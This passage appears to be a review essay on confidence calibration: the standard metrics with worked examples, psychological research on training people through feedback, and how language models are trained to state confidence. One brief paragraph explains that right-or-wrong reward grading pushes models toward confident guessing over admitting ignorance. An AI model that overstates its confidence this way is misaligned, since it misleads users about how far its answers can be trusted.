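# What research on training people to be calibrated implies for language models

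## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain. The same test works for a student taking a quiz or a language model, if they put a percentage on each answer. Psychologists have tried to train people to be calibrated since the 1950s. Machine-learning researchers began doing the same with language models around 2022, mostly with their own methods. The practical question is whether a language model can learn to state how sure it should be, and whether the research on training people can help.

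Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and put a probability on each. They then removed the problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average probability for these was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. The probabilities were far too high, but the order in which they ranked the problems was somewhat useful, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use such ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many would be solved.

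Some of that gap probably comes from the study's design. The model picked its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher, which could include problems that looked more tractable than they were. The ranking is also based on few independent successes, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. But selection alone does not plausibly explain a gap of 51 percentage points.

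### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gave the definition that psychologists still use. A judge is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true statements among those given a certain probability equals that probability. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, and one false statement rated at 70% doesn't show that a judge is miscalibrated. If someone rates 10,000 statements at 70% and only 25 are true, that person is poorly calibrated.

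Discrimination, also called resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is easy to confuse with calibration. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) distinguishes the two with an example from Liberman and Tversky. A doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy is calibrated, because about half of them are boys, but has no discrimination. A second doctor often says "100%" and is often wrong, but boys are still much more common among the children rated at 100% than among those rated at 0%. This doctor is badly calibrated, but the ratings are still informative. ChatGPT in the conjecture study resembles the second doctor.

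Here, overconfidence means the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the proportion of right answers. A person or model whose average stated confidence is below that proportion is underconfident.

### The measures, worked through on 100 answers

Suppose that a person or a model answers 100 short trivia questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
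|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Average confidence is 0.75 and 55 of the 100 answers are right, so overconfidence is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20.

A signed average of this kind can hide errors that cancel. If the answers given at 60% had been right 80% of the time, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75 and overconfidence would be zero, although neither percentage meant what it said. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by taking the gap within each group before averaging:

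$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in group $b$, $\bar p_b$ the average confidence in that group and $\bar y_b$ the share of its answers that are right. In the example both groups are off by 0.20, so ECE is 0.20. Real confidence values are scattered, so the researcher has to choose the boundaries between groups, and the choice affects the result. In the variant just described, a single wide group from 50% to 100% would give an ECE of zero, but two narrower groups would give 0.20.

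The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Each right answer at 90% adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one adds $0.81$. At 60%, a right answer adds $0.16$ and a wrong one adds $0.36$. The total is $35(0.01) + 15(0.81) + 20(0.16) + 30(0.36) = 26.5$, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.265. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a person gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

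What makes the Brier score hard to read is that it mixes several things together. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take it apart. If each group $b$ holds the answers given at one exact level of confidence $p_b$, and $\bar y$ is the overall share right, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome variability}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

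For the 100 answers, outcome variability is $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$. The calibration term is $0.20^2 = 0.04$, since both groups miss by 0.20. The two groups' shares of right answers, 70% and 40%, each differ from the overall 55% by 0.15, so the discrimination term is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. Adding the first two terms and subtracting the third gives 0.265, as before.

For a rain forecaster, outcome variability depends on the weather and says nothing about skill. It is different when people choose an answer and then rate it, because the outcome is now whether *they* were right. As Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, the variability term then reflects knowledge of the subject. This matters for comparisons between models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human volunteer, and they treat a lower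 Brier score as better calibration. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the volunteer 0.105, which looks like a tie. But the model got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%, so their variability terms are about 0.143 and 0.208. The model's confidence ratings therefore took about 0.04 off its score, and the volunteer's took off about 0.10. The model did well mostly by knowing more, the volunteer by marking guesses as guesses. (It was only one volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, and a quarter of the questions were ones that nobody could be expected to know.)

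To measure discrimination alone, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. The example has 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones, which makes 2,475 pairs. In $35 \times 30 = 1{,}050$ of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60%. In another $35 \times 15 + 20 \times 30 = 1{,}125$, the two are tied. The AUROC is therefore $(1{,}050 + 562.5)/2{,}475$, or about 0.65. In the conjecture study, the AUROC was 0.714, the ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. That Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that results from assigning 50% to every problem.

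Subtracting 20 percentage points from every confidence in the example turns 90% into 70% and 60% into 40%. The table below compares the result with the original and with a respondent who gives the same 100 answers but is 55% confident in each.

| | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (90% and 60%) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.265 | 0.65 |
| After subtracting 0.20 (70% and 40%) | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.65 |
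| 55% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

Subtraction removes all of the miscalibration and leaves discrimination unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. The flat 55% also has an ECE of zero, but it can't be used to tell which answers to check. Its Brier score is still better than the original's. If the only reported result is a fall in ECE, the training method could have produced either of the lower two rows.

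One hundred answers is also a small sample. With 50 answers in a group, chance alone moves the share of correct answers by six or seven points in either direction, which is enough to hide an error of 5 points but not one of 20. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a judge who said 20% where the truth was 35% and 80% where it was 70%. On a 100-item test, this judge could look perfectly calibrated as much as half the time.

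### The questions researchers put to people

Most of the human evidence comes from two kinds of question. In the more common kind, a person picks one of two answers and then rates their confidence in the choice from 50% to 100%. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) quotes a standard example, which asks whether absinthe is (a) a liqueur or (b) a precious stone. The scale starts at 50% because someone with no idea would be right about half the time by guessing, and someone who thinks their choice is probably wrong should switch to the other answer. The 100 answers above are unlikely to come from this kind of test, because the lower group was right 40% of the time and 40% is not on the scale. Questions with more than two options, or with none, allow the full range from 0% to 100%.

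The other kind of question asks for a number, such as the length of the Nile. The researcher sets a confidence level, such as 90%, and the person gives a low and a high figure that they are 90% sure the true value lies between. The researcher then counts how many ranges contain the true value. A calibrated person's 90% ranges contain it nine times in ten, but in the studies that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% ranges contain it less than half the time. In the research that Lichtenstein and colleagues surveyed, ranges that should have missed 2% of true values missed between 20% and 50% of them.

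Psychologists use the term overprecision for giving ranges that are too narrow for the confidence claimed. Moore and Healy distinguish it from overestimation, which is thinking you did better than you did, and from overplacement, which is wrongly thinking you did better than others. They also note that questions like the absinthe one, which ask how sure someone is of an answer, can't separate overprecision from overestimation, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating your chance of being right. The distinction matters because overestimation turns into underestimation on easy tasks, while overprecision varies in degree but seldom reverses.

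### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Stone and Opel give rough boundaries for two-option questions: overconfidence when people get 50–70% right, underconfidence at 80–100%, and the best calibration in between. Across 16 experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, accuracy ran from 43% to 92%, while average confidence only ran from 65% to 86%. The people did adjust to difficulty, but by less than half as much as they needed to. (On the very hardest tests they could not have adjusted fully, given a scale that stops at 50%.)

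*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most likely explanation for overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and a change in difficulty moves accuracy more than it moves confidence. When a test gets harder, accuracy therefore falls further than confidence, and when it gets easier, accuracy rises further. This explanation doesn't depend on vanity, so there is no reason to think it applies to people but not to language models.

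Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models on six sets of questions and found average confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%. To vary only the difficulty, they had the models guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age already reached, and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities come from American life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The effect was fairly strong overall but much weaker in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and not every model is overconfident. In the ConfidenceBench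 tests, a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was underconfident on all four types of question.

The hard–easy effect makes studies of training difficult to interpret, because people can seem to become better calibrated when the questions have only become easier for them. In an early experiment, some participants studied labelled samples of European and American handwriting. This is environmental feedback, which means information about the subject being judged rather than about whether one's answers were right or how well calibrated one is. These participants then identified 71% of new samples correctly, against 51% for people who had studied unlabelled samples, and they were also much better calibrated. But people are best calibrated at around 71% accuracy anyway. Stone and Opel accept the original experimenters' conclusion that the hard–easy effect accounts for the gain in calibration.

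### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The result is a program that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, and then with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model at this stage should be close to calibrated in the sense that the total probability it gives to the texts it rates as likely is close to the share of real text that falls among them.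 A model calibrated in this sense still makes errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of examples of the desired output, typically questions with good answers, and the model learns to answer instead of rambling. The examples can contain any text, including a percentage at the end of each answer. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained two models to state confidence this way in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. Deciding which percentage to write is the difficult part.

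In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. There are two main sources of reward, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) defines them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network trained on their preferences scores the model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a simple rule checks each answer against a reference, as is possible in mathematics. A right-or-wrong check ignores stated confidence, so a correct answer given with 60% confidence earns the same reward as one given with 99%. It also favours guessing, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of grading, which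 most public tests of models share, for much of the confident falsehood that survives training.

### Where to read a model's confidence

Researchers can measure a person's confidence only from what the person reports or how they bet. They can measure a language model's confidence in three ways, which do not always give the same result.

Token probabilities are the numbers that the model computes anyway in choosing each next token. To get one figure for a whole answer, researchers often take the geometric mean. For an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, this is

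$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \ell_i\right)$$

Reading the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer takes no extra computation, but many companies do not release these probabilities. They also reflect uncertainty about wording as well as fact, since a model may split its probability between "Bush" and "George W. Bush". Written reasoning can also distort them. Michael and colleagues noticed that once a model has written that the answer should be C, it gives the token "C" a high probability in its final answer, however good or bad the reasoning was.

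Agreement among repeated samples is a simpler measure of confidence. The researcher asks the same question $n$ times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of answers that match the most common one, so 8 matching answers out of 10 give a confidence of 0.8. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts. Only the disagreement between the dates showed that the model didn't know. One drawback of the method is that the model has to run $n$ times for each question. A more serious one is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and Steyvers and colleagues did find that raw agreement scores were overconfident.

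Stated confidence is the percentage, or the phrase such as "fairly sure", that the model writes with its answer. It requires only one run and no access to the model's internals, and it is the only one of these readings that an ordinary user sees. But the model produces it like any other text, and it reflects habits from human writing. In the life-expectancy test, 91.4% of the percentages from models without the reasoning step were multiples of five. Before training, the two models that Steyvers and colleagues studied mostly gave a few values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. So little spread leaves little room for discrimination, and on grade-school mathematics problems one of the models, GPT-4.1-mini, had an AUROC of 0.53.

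Researchers have not settled which measure of a model's confidence is best. Token probabilities may become less calibrated during RLHF, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that asking such a model to state its confidence as a number can give better-calibrated results, though asking alone does not reliably fix overconfidence. Michael and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models where they could compare the two. But Steyvers and colleagues cite work in which stated confidence reveals less about whether answers are correct than token probabilities and repeated samples do. If they are right, a model without calibration training already has usable information about its own errors that its stated percentage does not reflect.

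## How people learn calibration from feedback

People learning to be calibrated can get three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is whether each answer was right, as when a student rates an answer at 90% and then learns that it was wrong. Performance feedback is a summary of calibration or discrimination over many answers. For example, the student might learn after a long quiz that only 35 of the 50 answers rated at 90% were right. Environmental feedback is information about the subject itself, such as the labelled handwriting samples that some people studied before judging new ones.

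Outcome feedback, in which people learn only whether each answer was right, is the most common kind in daily life. It is hard to learn calibration from because a single wrong answer is almost no evidence of poor calibration. To judge their calibration, people would have to remember every confidence rating, group their answers by rating and count the right ones at each level. Performance feedback provides those counts for them.

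As in the handwriting experiment, environmental feedback can improve calibration just by making people more accurate. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe an experiment by Michael Dougherty in which people studied the symptoms and diseases of either 80 or 240 fictitious patients. They then diagnosed 48 new patients and gave a probability for each diagnosis. Those who had studied 240 patients got more diagnoses right but were about as confident as the others, so their calibration improved. They may have learned nothing about how to judge their own answers. (Stone and Opel compared environmental with performance feedback directly, using slides of art.)

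### Training with a summary of one's own answers

Research on calibration training starts with the psychologists Pauline Adams and Joe Adams, who reported in 1958 and 1961 that people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely after feedback. Most studies over the next two decades used general-knowledge questions and also found some improvement.

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the most intensive of these programmes. In its first experiment, each participant completed 11 sessions of 200 questions. After each session, the experimenters reviewed the participant's results with them, including measures of overconfidence and a graph of stated confidence against the share of answers that were right. They never revealed the correct answer to any question, so participants received performance feedback without outcome feedback.

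The participants improved considerably, but almost all the gain came right after the first summary. The other ten sessions, with 2,000 more questions, added little. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then ran a second experiment with only three sessions and found the same pattern. In both experiments, the improvement carried over only partly to other tasks.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested why such training might work. People's confidence generally rises with their accuracy, so they must have some sense of which answers are less likely to be right. But they may not know what number to attach to a given feeling of confidence. If so, someone who sees on a graph that they are right 70% of the time when they feel "90%" sure can correct the number immediately, and ten more graphs won't add much.

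The two experiments trained only 24 people, and about a third of them used probabilities well on some tasks before training. That leaves less room for improvement than the usual description of people as overconfident suggests. Fewer untrained people seem to do well across a whole test. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* (1981), a later report by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, found that only six of 71 untrained participants were well calibrated. Some of the 71 had received a long explanation of what calibration is and how the experimenters would measure it, but this made no difference to their performance, so an explanation does not replace seeing one's own results.

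### Whether the improvement lasts

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trained people three to twelve months later for *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980). They compared this group with 12 untrained people and with eight people, including themselves, who had read the research on overconfidence. Everyone answered the same 500 two-option questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants.

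| | Untrained | Trained | Readers of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration term of the Brier score | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers rated at 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group was the best calibrated. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy, measured as the square root of the calibration term, was about 7 percentage points for the trained group and 11 for the untrained group. The trained people also still said "100%" sparingly. The eight people who had read the research had overcorrected and were all underconfident.

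But the test's difficulty may have favored the trained group. The last row of the table divides the rise in average confidence from hard questions to easy ones by the rise in accuracy, so someone who adjusted fully to difficulty would score 1. The trained people scored no better than the untrained, and they still showed the hard–easy effect. From these patterns Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where they got 63% right, and the untrained group on one where they got 78% right. The actual test was much closer to the 63% level, and it was about as hard as the questions the trained group had practiced on. On an easier test, the untrained group could have been better calibrated. The experimenters had also asked only the trained group to be as well calibrated as possible. So the retest is reasonable evidence that people keep a lower general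 level of confidence for months, but weak evidence that they stay better calibrated.

### Outcome feedback compared with performance feedback

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, directly compared outcome feedback with performance feedback. Participants forecast football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts each and received feedback before each of the last three. One group received outcome feedback. The others received performance feedback about either their calibration, their discrimination, or measures from the covariance decomposition, a different way of splitting the Brier score.

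Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to give probabilities that were too high. The improvement came in one step, between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that calibration feedback worked and that the improvement was sudden.

Sieck and Arkes had less success. They asked people to play a lawyer predicting whether prospective jurors favour letting terminally ill patients end their own lives. The jurors were real respondents to an American survey, and participants saw five facts about each one, such as age and church attendance. Participants judged one block of jurors with or without feedback, then a test block of 60 without feedback. In most conditions they could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right about three-quarters of the time.

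| Feedback before the test block | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, no equation** | | | |
| None | 76% | 61% | 15 points |
| Outcome of each of 120 judgments | 75% | 62% | 13 points |
| **Experiment 2, equation available** | | | |
| Outcomes only | 74% | 67% | 7 points |
| Outcomes and a calibration graph | 73% | 67% | 6 points |
| **Experiment 3, equation available at test** | | | |
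| None | 74% | 64% | 10 points |
| Calibration graph and questions about it | 74% | 68% | 6 points |

In the first experiment, people learned the truth about each of 120 jurors immediately after judging them and were no better calibrated afterwards in any way that the statistics could detect. In the second, some participants also saw bar charts of their average confidence next to their percentage of right answers. That didn't help either. (The table leaves out the participants whom Sieck and Arkes told to keep track of how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation. This did not reduce overconfidence.)

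In their third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the feedback harder to ignore. After viewing the graph, participants had to enter from memory their average confidence, their percentage of right answers, and the direction and amount by which they should adjust their confidence. The computer did not let them continue until every entry was correct. Overconfidence fell from 10 points to 6 because accuracy rose, while average confidence stayed at 74%. Participants who received this feedback looked at the equation on 68% of the trials, against 48% in the control group, and so they got more jurors right.

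A smaller check without the equation shows the enhanced feedback's effect on confidence more clearly. Average confidence was 71.1% with the feedback and 74.6% without it, while accuracy was nearly the same. The difference in confidence was significant only on a one-tailed test, and people who received the feedback were still about 13 points overconfident.

An ordinary graph failed here, although it had worked for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Sieck and Arkes point out that the earlier training was more extensive, and they suspect that their own participants dismissed the first block as unusually tricky or ignored the graph. Both are harder to do when an experimenter is going through the results with you. The second experiment also had less overconfidence to remove than the first, only about 7 points.

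The failure of outcome feedback has several possible explanations, and Sieck and Arkes did not try to decide between them. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed that people's confidence depends mainly on how often they are right and much less on how often they are wrong. Someone who is right 62% of the time therefore has many successes to support their confidence. Another explanation is that people treat each miss as a reason to change their method. When the clues are only roughly reliable, even the best method misses often, so people may abandon a good one. Sieck had proposed that people judge a new case by the first few similar cases that come to mind. If so, remembering 120 outcomes is not much better than remembering ten.

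School and university exams give similar results over a longer period. In *Even After Thirteen Class Exams, Students Are Still Overconfident* (2017), Foster, Was and colleagues studied students who predicted their exam scores rather than rating single answers. The students remained overconfident even though they had every grade to learn from. Sieck and Arkes also describe a psychology course where students were overconfident on quizzes. A section that received calibration training scored higher on later tests than a control section. The higher scores are a gain in knowledge, perhaps because the students found out what they needed to study.

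Outcome feedback sometimes works. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) had people forecast stock prices with one of three kinds of feedback: plain outcomes, outcomes in the same format as the forecasts, or performance feedback with an overall score and detailed calibration information. Calibration improved in all three groups, but forecasting skill did not improve in the group given plain outcomes. Because every group's calibration improved, the cause could also have been practice or a market that had become easier to predict. Bolger and Önkal-Atay, in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, argued that feedback should work under favourable conditions, and tested this by having people predict ranges for the future values of time series. The ranges were too narrow at first and improved significantly after feedback, apparently because people had learned how noisy the series were,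 which would make this at least partly environmental learning.

On balance, performance feedback has improved calibration more consistently than outcome feedback, provided people have to engage with it. Outcome feedback alone helped in some forecasting tasks but not in others.

### How much feedback, and how soon

One good summary of people's performance seems to produce most of the improvement they will make. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants saw their summary after answering 200 questions. Benson and Önkal's participants improved once they had received feedback on two sets of 55 forecasts. In Sieck and Arkes's study, a summary of 60 judgments slightly lowered confidence. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, reports on 153 business students who made 52 forecasts of American college football over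 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced their overconfidence. The study was exploratory and used statistical matching to make the groups comparable, so its result is less secure than that of a randomised experiment.

Chance error may explain why the gain is so quick and then stops. If someone spreads 200 answers evenly over six levels of confidence, from 50% to 100%, each level has about 33 answers. If 70% of those are right in the long run, chance alone moves the observed share by about 8 percentage points in either direction. With 55 answers, each level has about nine, and chance moves the share by 15 points. Overall accuracy is much steadier, with chance errors of about 3 points for 200 answers and 6 for 55. A single summary can therefore show people fairly reliably that they are 10 points too confident on average, but not much about which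 levels are wrong. They can learn in one session to lower their confidence overall. *The Psychology of Confidence*, the 1983 final report from Perceptronics, the contract research firm where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, warns that small samples can give unreliable feedback to people trying to improve.

There is much less evidence about timing. The usual advice is to give feedback quickly. For example, Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, recommend prompt, unambiguous feedback and clear incentives for people to be candid about their uncertainty. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved even though they got feedback only after 200 questions, and Sieck and Arkes's participants did not improve with feedback after every judgment. The content of the feedback evidently mattered more than a delay of an hour or so. None of these experiments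 varied the delay while keeping the content the same, so they can't show what happens when feedback takes months or years, as it often does in medicine or politics.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of people who are well calibrated without any laboratory training. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), cites a study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler in which experienced forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. Expert bridge players are another example. In 1987 Gideon Keren asked bridge players for the probability that they would make their contract, which means winning at least as many tricks as they had promised. According to Sieck and Arkes, the experts were extremely well calibrated and the less experienced players were overconfident.

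Keren's explanation was that the experts had far more practice at a highly structured task with regular outcome feedback. Weather forecasting fits this explanation, since forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. In both activities the events also resemble one another, so a forecaster can use last week's mistakes about rain for tomorrow's forecast. General-knowledge questions can be so unrelated that a mistake about the length of the Nile doesn't help with a question about absinthe.

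This is plausible, but comparing experts with beginners cannot establish it. Every bridge player learns the result of each hand within minutes, so the experts had received more feedback than the beginners but had not received it faster. The experts were also more skilled, and they may have been a selected group, since people who judge their own chances poorly lose more often and may give up before becoming experts. Better players may also have made more of their contracts, and as the hard–easy effect shows, higher accuracy by itself reduces overconfidence.

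Weather forecasters have a further advantage because, as Dawid mentions, the information in front of them may include a computer system's forecast or an analysis of past climate. Someone who starts from a sound forecast and adjusts it slightly will look well calibrated even if they have learned little about their own confidence. The Perceptronics report treats the role of experience only as an assumption one might make, and calls for research on how much training, with what kind of feedback, works best.

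Studies that follow the same forecasters over time avoid the selection problem. Murphy and the Dutch meteorologist Harald Daan reported in 1984 that forecasters in the Netherlands did better after receiving feedback on their calibration. But they compared the project's first year with its second, and by the second year the forecasters had more experience as well as feedback.

Keren's explanation does not easily account for Sieck and Arkes's juror task, in which people remained overconfident despite immediate outcomes, 120 repetitions and very similar cases. Perhaps 120 cases are far too few, and the thousands of hands a bridge expert plays are enough. Outcomes may also lead to good calibration only when people keep score, which turns the outcomes into performance feedback. The evidence from these professions makes it likely that feedback contributes to good calibration, but not that prompt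 feedback on similar events is enough.

### What a rational judge should expect

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) also gives a mathematical reason to think that feedback matters. It considers a coherent judge, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, including the rule for updating on new information. Such a judge always expects to be calibrated if they learn the outcome of each event before assessing the next. Without outcome feedback, a coherent judge who has no reason to treat one event in a set differently from another expects to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

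Dawid gives a proof for the case with feedback. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\hat Y_i$ be the judge's probability for it, given everything the judge has seen so far. By the definition of a probability, the judge expects the error to be zero on average:

$$E\left[\,Y_i-\hat Y_i \mid \text{everything seen before event } i\,\right]=0$$

A coherent judge would already have used any hint that past errors gave about the next one. So the judge's errors on events given a probability close to 30% have no predictable direction. They cancel in the long run, and the judge is certain that about 30% of those events will happen. The same argument applies to any other way of selecting events that doesn't depend on how they turn out.

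Without feedback, you can give coherent probabilities and still look badly calibrated. Suppose you are about to take a 100-question quiz and think it equally likely to be fair or tricky. You would get 80% right on a fair quiz and 40% on a tricky one, so your probability of being right on any one question is $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.6$. If you never learn any outcomes, 60% is the coherent answer on all 100 questions. But you expect to get either about 80 right, which will make you look badly underconfident, or about 40, which will make you look badly overconfident. This happens because the outcomes are not independent for you. Learning whether one answer was right would give you a clue about which kind of quiz you are taking.

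Outcome feedback solves this problem. If eight of your first ten answers are right, the odds that the quiz is fair rise from 1:1 to about 28:1, and the probability you assign to getting the next question right rises to about 79%. After a few early errors, your stated confidence comes close to your accuracy.

*Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, a 1977 paper by Michael Harrison, argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never see any two events as independent. The height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury are unrelated, but if you are overconfident, you are probably overconfident about both. This helps explain how Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training could work without revealing any answers. The summary gave people information about their own calibration, which affected all their answers.

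The theorem, though, only covers what a judge expects to happen. Dawid considered this a serious problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each day a coherent forecaster names a temperature they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and over a long period the maximum is above it on 80% of days. Most people would conclude that the forecaster is biased. But the forecaster's own probabilities rule out a lasting bias in advance, so a forecaster who sticks to them has to attribute the record to chance, however strong the evidence becomes.

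Actual calibration also requires that the truth be among the possibilities the judge takes seriously. Dawid's example is a forecaster who believes rain has the same unknown chance every day and at first considers every value of that chance equally likely. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, this forecaster gives rain a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$, which is 69.6% after 70 rainy days in 100. If the share of rainy days settles down, the forecasts settle with it and become calibrated, but they are then nearly the same every day, so they have almost no discrimination.

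Sieck and Arkes's participants were still 13 points too confident after seeing 120 outcomes, so they were not using the outcomes as a coherent judge would. Kadane and Lichtenstein did not see their own result as a reason for training. They thought efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced, although studies of calibration could help psychologists develop theories of confidence.

Kadane and Fischhoff later added an objection to correcting probabilities by a fixed rule. Suppose a judge gives each of four horses a 25% chance of winning a race, and past results suggest turning every 25% into 20%. The corrected chances add up to only 80%. Kadane and Fischhoff prove that a rule must leave every number unchanged if it depends only on the number stated, applies to every kind of event and always produces proper probabilities. The proof does not cover a correction that applies only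 to the statement "the answer I chose is right", because such a correction treats that statement differently from others. People can learn this sort of correction from a calibration graph.

The practical objection is harder to avoid. Because of the hard–easy effect, the right correction depends on how difficult the questions are. Someone who learns on a hard quiz to subtract ten points from every confidence rating will do worse on an easy quiz than if they had learned nothing.

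## How feedback is turned into confidence targets for language models

A person who sees a calibration graph still has to work out what to change. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer works this out beforehand by choosing the confidence percentage in each training example. A single answer is either right or wrong, so the only target it can provide is 100% or 0%. To get a target such as 45%, researchers have to pool the outcomes of many answers, and their methods differ mainly in which answers they pool.

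### Early methods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, set confidence targets by type of question. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 100 arithmetic questions of each of many types and used the share it got right as the target for all 100. This produced about 10,000 examples, including some that paired correct answers with low confidence. For example, GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the target was 19% because it usually got that type of rounding wrong. Lin and colleagues concede that, under this method, a model that fails at most two-digit multiplication would learn to doubt that 10 × 10 is 100.

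The method still worked fairly well on questions unlike those used in training. The training questions all involved addition, subtraction or similar tasks with one correct answer. On new questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better). Giving every answer the single confidence level that worked best in training would have scored 0.341. But the model was underconfident on the new questions, which were easier for it. Its median accuracy across question types was 65% on the new questions and 21% on the training questions.

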